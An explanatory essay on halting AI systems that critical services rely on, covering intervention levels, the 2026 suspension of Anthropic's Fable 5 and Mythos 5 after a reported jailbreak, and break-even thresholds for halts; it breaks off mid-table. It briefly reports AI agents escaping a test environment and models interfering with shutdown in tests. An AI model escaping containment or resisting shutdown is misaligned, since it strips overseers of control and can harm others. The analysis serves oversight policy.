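# Halting an AI system that critical services depend on: who decides, on what evidence, how fast, and what a false alarm costs

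## What it means to halt an AI system, and what counts as a false alarm

Halting an AI system means deliberately stopping it from operating. A halt can be as small as suspending one customer's account or as large as shutting down the whole system everywhere it runs. It applies to systems already in use, unlike proposals to slow the development of new ones. Politicians and journalists usually call the means of halting a system a "kill switch", a phrase from factories, where one switch can shut off every machine in the building.

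A false alarm is a signal of danger when there is no danger that would justify a halt. If a false alarm halts a chatbot that writes birthday poems, the halt does little harm. Halting a system that a hospital or a bank has built its work around can do serious harm, but halting it too late when the danger is real can do more.

The question became urgent in 2026. In June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models from all customers, and in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out that neither stop rested on a law written for AI: the government used export controls, and Hugging Face relied on its own defences. Bills followed, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives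 introduced in late July. It was still in committee in mid-September, when Hall surveyed the idea for *Scientific American* in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. On 18 September, according to The Indian Express (2026), California's governor told a panel of experts to study kill switches, nearly two years after he had vetoed a bill that required them. In October, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complained that it was still unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

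### How an AI service reaches its users

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so companies that sell access to their strongest models normally keep the weights to themselves. They load the weights onto specialised chips in data centres, often in several places at once. A customer's software sends a request over the internet to these chips, which compute and return an answer. The customer has an account and a digital key that opens the connection, but no copy of the model.

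The developer is the company that builds an AI model and usually runs it for others, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own service, such as a hospital that has a model draft discharge letters or a bank that has one screen payments. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers life, security or the economy, such as power, water, health care, payments and communications. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for roughly what developer means here, but Perez points out that a firm legally becomes a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The company that trained the model and still runs it then loses that status for that system, so the duty to act can pass to the party less able to stop it.

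Many deployers now connect a model to a program that carries out its instructions, and the combination is an agent. When someone asks the model to send an email, it only produces a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the email. Perez insists on this distinction because it matters for stopping an agent. The program is ordinary software, so an administrator can stop it by revoking its password or cutting its connection, whatever the model goes on producing.

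### The levels at which a halt can act

Anyone who wants to stop a misbehaving system therefore has to choose where to do it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026), a November briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the possible places "intervention levels". Whoever has technical control over the switch at a given level need not be the company that built the system. Each level offers both surgical and blunt actions. The table combines CSET's examples with Perez's list of intervention sites and their usual controllers. A few cells are straightforward inferences.

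| Level | A narrow halt | A broad halt | Who usually controls it | What may carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Suspend one user or one session | Suspend everyone outside an approved list | Developer, or the deployer for its own users | Users whom the developer cannot identify because they come through a deployer's application |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Cut one agent off from one tool | Revoke all the keys an agent holds | Deployer | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route |
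| Model service | Disable one capability | Withdraw the model from every customer | Developer | Programs acting on instructions that the model has already issued |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the connections among many addresses | Whoever operates the connection | Anything running outside the blocked part |
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Withhold authorisation from many chips | Data-centre operator; in some proposals the chip maker or a regulator | The same work on other chips |
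| Data centre | Cut power to the machines that host the model | Cut power to the whole site | Data-centre operator or electricity utility | Copies in other data centres |

Operators can halt an AI system most selectively through its accounts and credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. In a typical use described in TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, a financial agent starts routing transactions wrongly, and the firm disables it and blocks its access until staff have restored the last configuration known to work. Few people outside the firm need to notice this kind of halt.

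The developer has more options at the level of the model service than the word "switch" implies. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for handling incidents with advanced models, lists sixteen kinds of restriction short of shutdown. A developer can cap the number of requests per hour, filter dangerous outputs, or remove the model's access to the web and other tools. Removal from the market and powering off come after these in the list.

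Many of the methods for halting AI at the chip level are still only proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips, and limits on the connections between chips, among the controls that data centres could adopt. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could wait for a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrived. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something similar in 2024, in which a chip would run only with a licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against determined attempts to get round them. Such a design could also cause a halt that nobody wanted, because a broken link to the authorities would stop the chips. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found none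 in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

None of this is hard to do locally. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall, but he called doing it worldwide almost impossible. Developers spread their systems over many data centres, and The Indian Express notes that those centres have backup systems to save the work in an outage, so equipment meant for reliability also makes the systems harder to stop. Helen Toner, CSET's director, said in an interview reported in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some systems also run on computing power outside any one government's reach. The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill for much the same reason, saying that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere.

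*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three conditions that the off-switch argument takes for granted: people must spot the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt those parts without creating a greater hazard. All three plainly hold for the misrouting financial agent, but the third becomes harder to meet as the halt becomes broader.

Suppose the agent belongs to a bank. If the bank revokes the agent's credentials, its staff do one job by hand for a while. If the developer suspends the bank's account, every tool the bank has built on the developer's model fails at once. If the developer withdraws the model, tools also fail at every other bank, hospital and utility that uses it. A power cut at the data centre may even take down services that have no connection with AI. Feldgoise and colleagues make the general point that broader interventions may cause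 more collateral damage. An intervention's breadth is separate from its level, though, so a developer that withdraws a model without touching any hardware may do far more damage than a technician who disconnects a chip.

The damage from a shutdown depends on who relies on the service. *Deployment Corrections* warns that a full shutdown could break customers' applications and, in certain industries, lead to loss of life. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, argues that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down over one bad agent would do more damage than the incident. A software vendor has an interest in that conclusion, and it does not apply in every case. Feldgoise and colleagues think that an agent that has escaped its test environment without its deployer's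 knowledge may call for several broad measures at once. They say that before issuing any order, officials should establish where the incident originates, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

An agent may have sent messages, placed orders or changed records before it is halted, and Perez stresses that no interruption at any level undoes these actions. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

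### Four ways the decision can turn out

The danger may be real or not, and someone may halt the system or let it keep running, so there are four possible outcomes. The red stop button beside an escalator, which is Perez's starting point, can illustrate them.

A **justified halt** occurred in July 2026, when an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a rider and somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. A **missed alarm** is a real danger that raises no signal or whose signal people dismiss. One occurred on the same escalator five months earlier, when a man fell at the bottom and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

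A prankster who presses the button causes a **wrongful halt**, and the sudden stop can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it worried about this. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. The fourth outcome, a **correct decision to carry on**, goes unreported. For example, an attendant hears a rider shriek, sees that she has only dropped her phone, and leaves the escalator running.

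The attendant had a false alarm but no wrongful halt. A false alarm is a signal, and it does damage only if somebody acts on it. A halt can also be wrongful when the alarm is true, if the response goes much further than the danger required. A wrongful halt doesn't imply bad faith, since a person can press the button on evidence that looked strong and still be mistaken.

For AI, the published record is weighted towards one of these outcomes. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. That figure may support halting more often, but it includes cases in which no stop was possible. And because the database collects harms, it will contain few alarms that somebody rightly ignored, and it is a poor place to look for halts that prevented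 nothing.

### Three kinds of wrongful halt

The simplest kind of false alarm is a halt when there was **no danger at all**. For example, a monitoring tool mistakes a hospital's authorised security test for an attack, and the developer suspends the hospital's account. Better evidence would have prevented the suspension.

A halt can be **too wide** even when the danger is real, as when one customer's agent is stealing data and the developer withdraws the model from everybody. More evidence does not help here. The developer needs a way to halt the model more selectively, and has to build it beforehand. *Deployment Corrections* works through an imagined case in which a developer discovers that users are running agents for political sabotage and industrial espionage. The developer brings back an hourly cap on requests but exempts customers on a list drawn up in advance, such as emergency services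 and energy companies. It also contacts safety-critical customers missing from the list to discuss backup systems. A developer without such a list may only be able to halt the model for everyone, and most of the fault then lies in the preparation rather than in the decision on the day.

A halt can also be **too long**. The firm with the misrouting financial agent has a clear end point, because its halt lasts until the working configuration is back and someone has investigated. In the imagined case, the cap on requests stays for several months while the developer identifies the culprits and adds other safeguards. Whether that is too long depends on when the danger ended, which could be well before anyone thinks to check. A halt can be right when it begins and become wrongful later, if the system stays off after the danger has passed. Somebody needs to be responsible for watching for that change,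 since nothing visible happens when it occurs.

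## The eighteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, an order from the US Commerce Department led the company to switch both models off for all customers worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which reconstructs the first days from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved, reports that this was the first time the US government had stepped in to limit the release of a leading AI model. Most of what is known about those days comes from similar unnamed sources, most of whom were on one side or the other.

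### The launch and the warning

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 is the public version, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets past them must still do more to reach anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin. A way of getting past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

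According to sources on Anthropic's side, the government knew the launch was coming. A source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had notified officials several times and heard no objection. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, report a stronger claim from a similar source, that the government helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release.

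Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The two sides then quarrelled over an earlier version of Mythos, which Anthropic had been giving to selected organisations since April. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about fifty more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, and so before anybody had reported a flaw in it.

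The report of a flaw came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had been handling Mythos because of the threat it could pose to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

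On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Korean outlet Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, that the administration judged the evidence sufficient, and that about six senior officials took part in three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He told them the jailbreak was narrow and no serious threat, and refused the request.

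The two sides describe that day differently. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, quotes the White House side as calling the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic's side says that officials called at 1pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. Both accounts could be true if the two sides argued for hours in the morning and the ultimatum came in the afternoon. The main dispute is whether anyone told the company before the ultimatum that national security was at stake. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that nobody had.

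According to Axios's hour-by-hour account, a 90-minute ultimatum expired at about 2.30pm with both models still running. The written order arrived at 5.21pm, roughly a day after Jassy's call with Bessent. Users lost access by about 10pm, about nine hours after the ultimatum was issued. People often describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the order, as the law firm Spencer Fane does in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), but in Axios's account they ended before the order arrived.

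### How an order about foreigners became a halt for everyone

The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, "until further notice" (quoted in News Times, 2026, from a copy that Bloomberg obtained). It did not tell Anthropic to shut anything down. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, but gave no facts to support it. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

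In this area of law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, plus any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The person's location makes no difference. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in Ohio has exported it to that person's home country. Blocking every connection from abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic needed to know the nationality of each person using the models, including people who reached them through another company's account, and had no reliable way to check. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic could be sure of obeying it only by cutting off everybody.

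The same problem explains why Mythos 5 was also suspended. Anthropic knew each organisation that used it, but those organisations employ foreigners. Anthropic does too, and Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests in passing that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. This is possible, since a worldwide outage puts more pressure on a government than a partial one. But the practical reason would have been enough, and S&P Global (2026) and Rozenshtein both accept it. Anthropic could have kept Americans online if it had already recorded its users' nationality, though people may not want AI companies to check passports.

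Once Anthropic had decided to shut the models down, doing so was technically easy, because it ran both as a service and had never distributed copies. Officials feared what people might do with a product that was working more or less as designed. The case therefore doesn't show whether anyone could stop an AI system that was out of control, or one whose developer refused to obey.

### Export control law as an off switch

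Congress wrote export control law to stop dangerous goods and know-how from leaving the country, not to halt AI services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules, and it can use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. They are attractive to a government in a hurry, and there were not yet any legal powers meant for AI emergencies.

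Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

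It isn't clear on either ground that answering a foreigner's question exports anything, because the model stays on the server. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. All three were still on the bureau's website. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

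Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the department might reply that access to a model could amount to handing over its technology, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The essay answers that the rules already exempt a close parallel, the compiled form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, although a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a compiled program an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

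Rozenshtein raises a second reply, that some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone develop tools for a cyberattack. This avoids the question of whether access is an export, because the user certainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and didn't specify any kind of answer.

The order's breadth is even harder to defend. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians. Rozenshtein nevertheless called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, before the letter was public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. The department withdrew the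 controls a week later.

On 18 June four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what evidence threshold the department had applied, who had done the technical evaluation, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, partly answered these questions at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he said that the order had gone through no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one.

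The suspension was hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Participation was voluntary and formally remains so. The order also explicitly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out, yet ten days after the signing one developer needed a licence. At the July hearing a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

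### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can supply those for any model. If they are right, a halt that waited for such safeguards would never have ended. By Thursday, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the two sides were working on a shared way of judging when a jailbreak is serious, which was a more attainable goal.

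Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, two weeks after the order. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners, and he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The exemption expressly included foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, which removed the problem that had taken Mythos 5 offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which also reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. All other Mythos 5 users and all Fable 5 users remained cut off.

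The reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could vet a hundred organisations but not the public. That concern does not explain as well why they halted Mythos 5, since its users did not need a jailbreak.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a report from the first weekend, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

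On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks they "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. It had also promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to lend staff and computing power to joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats Lutnick's conditions as concessions Anthropic made to get back online. That seems fair, since some of them concern future models and have no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe to switch back on.

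The order was lifted after eighteen days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and planned to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, even though the licence requirement no longer applied.

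### What the suspension cost

Nearly all the harm on record is described without figures. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but we can infer little from its reach about how many of them missed it. The model had been out for three days, so few organisations can have built anything important on it. Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, and customers could switch to those or to a competitor. The Next Web mentions paying customers going elsewhere and a competitive gap that widened by the day, but gives no figure for either.

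Cyber defenders had a stronger case that the suspension harmed them, because the whole purpose of Mythos 5 was to find flaws before criminals do. On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The number of signatures shows how strongly the profession felt, but it doesn't measure how many flaws went unfound during the suspension, and the reporting on the letter gives no figure.

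The loss to foreign governments is also unclear. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and Axios describes their cyber capabilities as "stunted". Neither source quantifies the loss or separates governments that had moved to Mythos 5 in its first three days from any still using the version released in April, so even the number of governments affected is uncertain.

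The political reaction is better documented. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Just Security noted that the order made Anthropic disable AI systems that America's allies depended on, a week after a presidential memorandum had declared that no company should be able to do this to America's national security staff.

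Reactions like these could turn into a real cost if foreign buyers start looking elsewhere. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, says in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that he has seen this happen with night-vision equipment, communications satellites, encryption and semiconductors. When America controlled them too tightly, customers switched to alternatives or other countries developed them. He also says that when controls are too loose, the technology ends up in China and Russia. Measuring the effect in this case would take years, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the eighteen-day suspension in June from Europeans' other reasons for wanting their own AI.

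This false alarm still has a small effect on Fable 5 users. Anthropic admits that the resulting new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than the old one did, so users now get a few more false alarms each day.

### Whether it was a false alarm

The suspension may not have been a false alarm. Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards but disagree about what an attacker would have gained.

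On 12 June Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. By 30 June it had tested this and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, which made the evidence sound somewhat milder than it was. Still, if the comparison is right, attackers could get the same help from other models while Fable 5 was switched off.

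Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, which is a reason to treat the results with caution. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, provided the nearest thing to an outside check. She read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents and that the model had done what defenders need it to do.

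The government's public case came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that Amodei had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. That complaint about the company's attitude may well be justified, but it doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

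The government has a better argument, which doesn't depend on what Amazon's researchers extracted. An official told Axios that other companies' models were no national security threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, the comparison with GPT-5.5 is irrelevant. Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to what Anthropic itself describes as the best hacking model in existence, and researchers had found a hole in those safeguards within days of the launch. The next hole might expose more of the model's hacking ability.

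Anthropic responds that it built in a safety margin. It expected people to find limited jailbreaks, so it blocked much harmless material to ensure that these would unlock only that material. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a jailbreak that would unlock everything, and as of the end of June nobody had found one. The dispute is therefore about how much the discovery of a limited jailbreak should change the estimated chance of a universal one. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the officials' remarks include such an estimate.

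The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's count. It is at most weak evidence of an admission of fault, since a company whose best product is switched off will fix whatever it takes to get it back. The classifier does count against Amodei's refusal on 12 June, because it shows that Anthropic could do what officials had asked in less than three weeks. It also counts against the ultimatum, because nobody trains and tests a classifier in 90 minutes, so "fix or withdraw" was in practice a demand to withdraw. The eventual remedy was far narrower than the halt, since it blocks only one kind of request and passes it to an older model.

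Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. If officials began that evaluation after Jassy's call, they finished it in about a day. When pressed on who does such work, Kessler named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has summarized their opinion accurately, the government's own specialists thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had been the reason for the halt.

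On the public evidence, the jailbreak was real but probably minor, and the halt was much wider than the jailbreak required. If there were good evidence of the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, an order against foreign users would seem much more reasonable, and Amazon's report would have been the less important part of the case for it.

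## How strong the evidence must be

Four members of the House asked the Commerce Department what evidence threshold it had applied to Fable 5. In effect, they were asking for the probability of real danger above which halting the system should do less harm, on average, than leaving it running. Anyone who decides whether to halt a system applies such a threshold, usually without calculating it. The calculation is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the numbers that go into it.

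### The break-even probability

Let F be the cost of a wrongful halt. Let M be the net loss that a justified halt averts, meaning the damage that the danger would have done minus the cost of the halt. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Someone who halts the system has a probability p of saving M and a probability 1 − p of wasting F, so halting is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

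which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful halt of a widely used model costs $200 million and a justified halt averts a net loss of $20 billion. Halting is then the better choice when the chance of danger exceeds 200 / 20,200, or about 1 per cent. An official who puts that chance at 2 per cent should halt the system, even though 49 out of 50 such halts would be unnecessary.

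Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic medical formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the same threshold. The paper also reports that few doctors use the formula, because its answers look implausibly far from what doctors do.

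The formula gives the wrong answer if p and M refer to different events. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and may need to stay on a drug that prevents clots but causes bleeding. If "disease" here means a new clot, the chance of a clot is counted twice, once as the probability of disease and again in the size of the benefit. They suggest treating the tendency to clot as certain. The doctor then asks whether the risk of a new clot without the drug exceeds the drug's harm divided by the share of clots it prevents.

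The Fable 5 dispute has this second form. Nobody disputed that the jailbreak existed, so its probability was 1, and the formula would then justify a halt whenever M is above zero. The decision depended instead on how likely the jailbreak was to lead to serious harm and how much of that harm a halt would prevent. Anthropic's comparison with other public models concerns how much a halt would prevent. Suppose the harm at stake is $20.2 billion and the halt costs $200 million either way. If the halt would prevent all the harm, a 1 per cent risk of that harm is enough to justify it. If attackers can get most of the same help elsewhere, so that the halt prevents only a tenth of the harm, the risk has to be about 10 per cent. The officials' worry about the next jailbreak concerns how likely serious harm is.

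Djulbegovic and colleagues also add a weight for what the decision-maker cares about. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot of equal severity has twice the threshold. An official may apply a similar weight for worse reasons, such as that the public will blame him for a disaster he failed to stop but will barely notice the cost of an unnecessary halt.

### What an alarm means when danger is rare

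The next step is to work out how probable danger is when an alarm goes off. Suppose, again with invented figures, that danger is present on 1 day in 10,000, and that the alarm goes off on 90 per cent of dangerous days and 1 per cent of safe ones. When the alarm goes off, the probability of danger is only about 0.9 per cent, though most people would guess that danger is likely.

Count what happens over 10,000 days, which is about 27 years. There is one dangerous day, and the alarm has a 90 per cent chance of catching it. There are 9,999 safe days, and the alarm goes off on about 100 of them. So of roughly 101 alarms, 0.9 on average is real. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after someone has seen its sign, does the same sum in one line:

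(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0089

About 0.9 per cent of alarms therefore signal real danger, just below the threshold of 0.99 per cent, and there are about 3.65 false alarms a year. An official who halts the system at every alarm will order about 100 false halts in 27 years, at a total cost of $20 billion, for a 90 per cent chance of averting a $20 billion loss. On average, this policy costs $73 million a year more than ignoring the alarm.

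That is a narrow loss. The official would break even if danger were present on 1 day in 9,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Nobody could tell those two rates apart for an event that happens about once every 25 years, so the formula alone cannot settle the decision for an alarm like this one.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare an event is when interpreting a test for it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how much this matters for software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, about twenty of them from real attacks. Even if the software catches every attack, about a third of its alarms are false when it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, and about 98 per cent are false when it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000.

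Axelsson also found that catching more attacks hardly raises the chance that an alarm is real. The same is true in the invented example, where raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent lifts that chance from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent, which only just reaches the threshold. Halving the false alarms lifts it to about 1.8 per cent. A developer with a limited monitoring budget would do better to spend it on reducing false alarms, at least until they are much rarer.

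Ignoring the alarm is also a poor policy. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The solutions are to gather more evidence before halting the system or to make the halt less disruptive.

### A second check or a cheaper halt

Suppose the official has a second monitor with the same error rates, and the two make errors independently. If both go off, the probability of danger rises from 0.9 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the official halts the system only when both go off, false halts fall from 3.65 a year to one in about 27 years. But this rule catches only 81 per cent of dangerous days, because either monitor can miss one.

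The improvement is this large only if the checks are independent. Two classifiers that read the same logs, or were trained on the same examples, will often make the same mistake. If the second monitor also goes off on half of the first one's false alarms, the danger is real only 1.6 per cent of the time when both go off. That is still enough to justify a halt in the example, but it is far below the 45 per cent for independent checks.

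A second check isn't always worth making. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, gave doctors two thresholds for deciding when to order a test. A doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between. With the invented figures, and a second monitor that is free and instant, the thresholds are about 0.011 per cent and 9 per cent. Under 0.011 per cent, even a second alarm would not justify a halt, and over 9 per cent, a halt would be justified even after an all-clear. The first alarm, at 0.9 per cent, is well inside the range where a second check is worthwhile. Real checks cost money and take time, during which the danger may grow, so the true range is narrower. How long an official can safely wait is a separate problem.

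The other option is to reduce F. Suppose the developer can disable one capability for $20 million, a tenth of the cost of a full halt, and that this averts half as much harm, $10 billion. The threshold for this partial halt is 0.2 per cent. A single alarm easily meets that threshold, so the official doesn't need to wait.

| Rule | Chance of danger when the rule is met | Threshold | False halts | Average yearly result, compared with never halting |
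|---|---|---|---|---|
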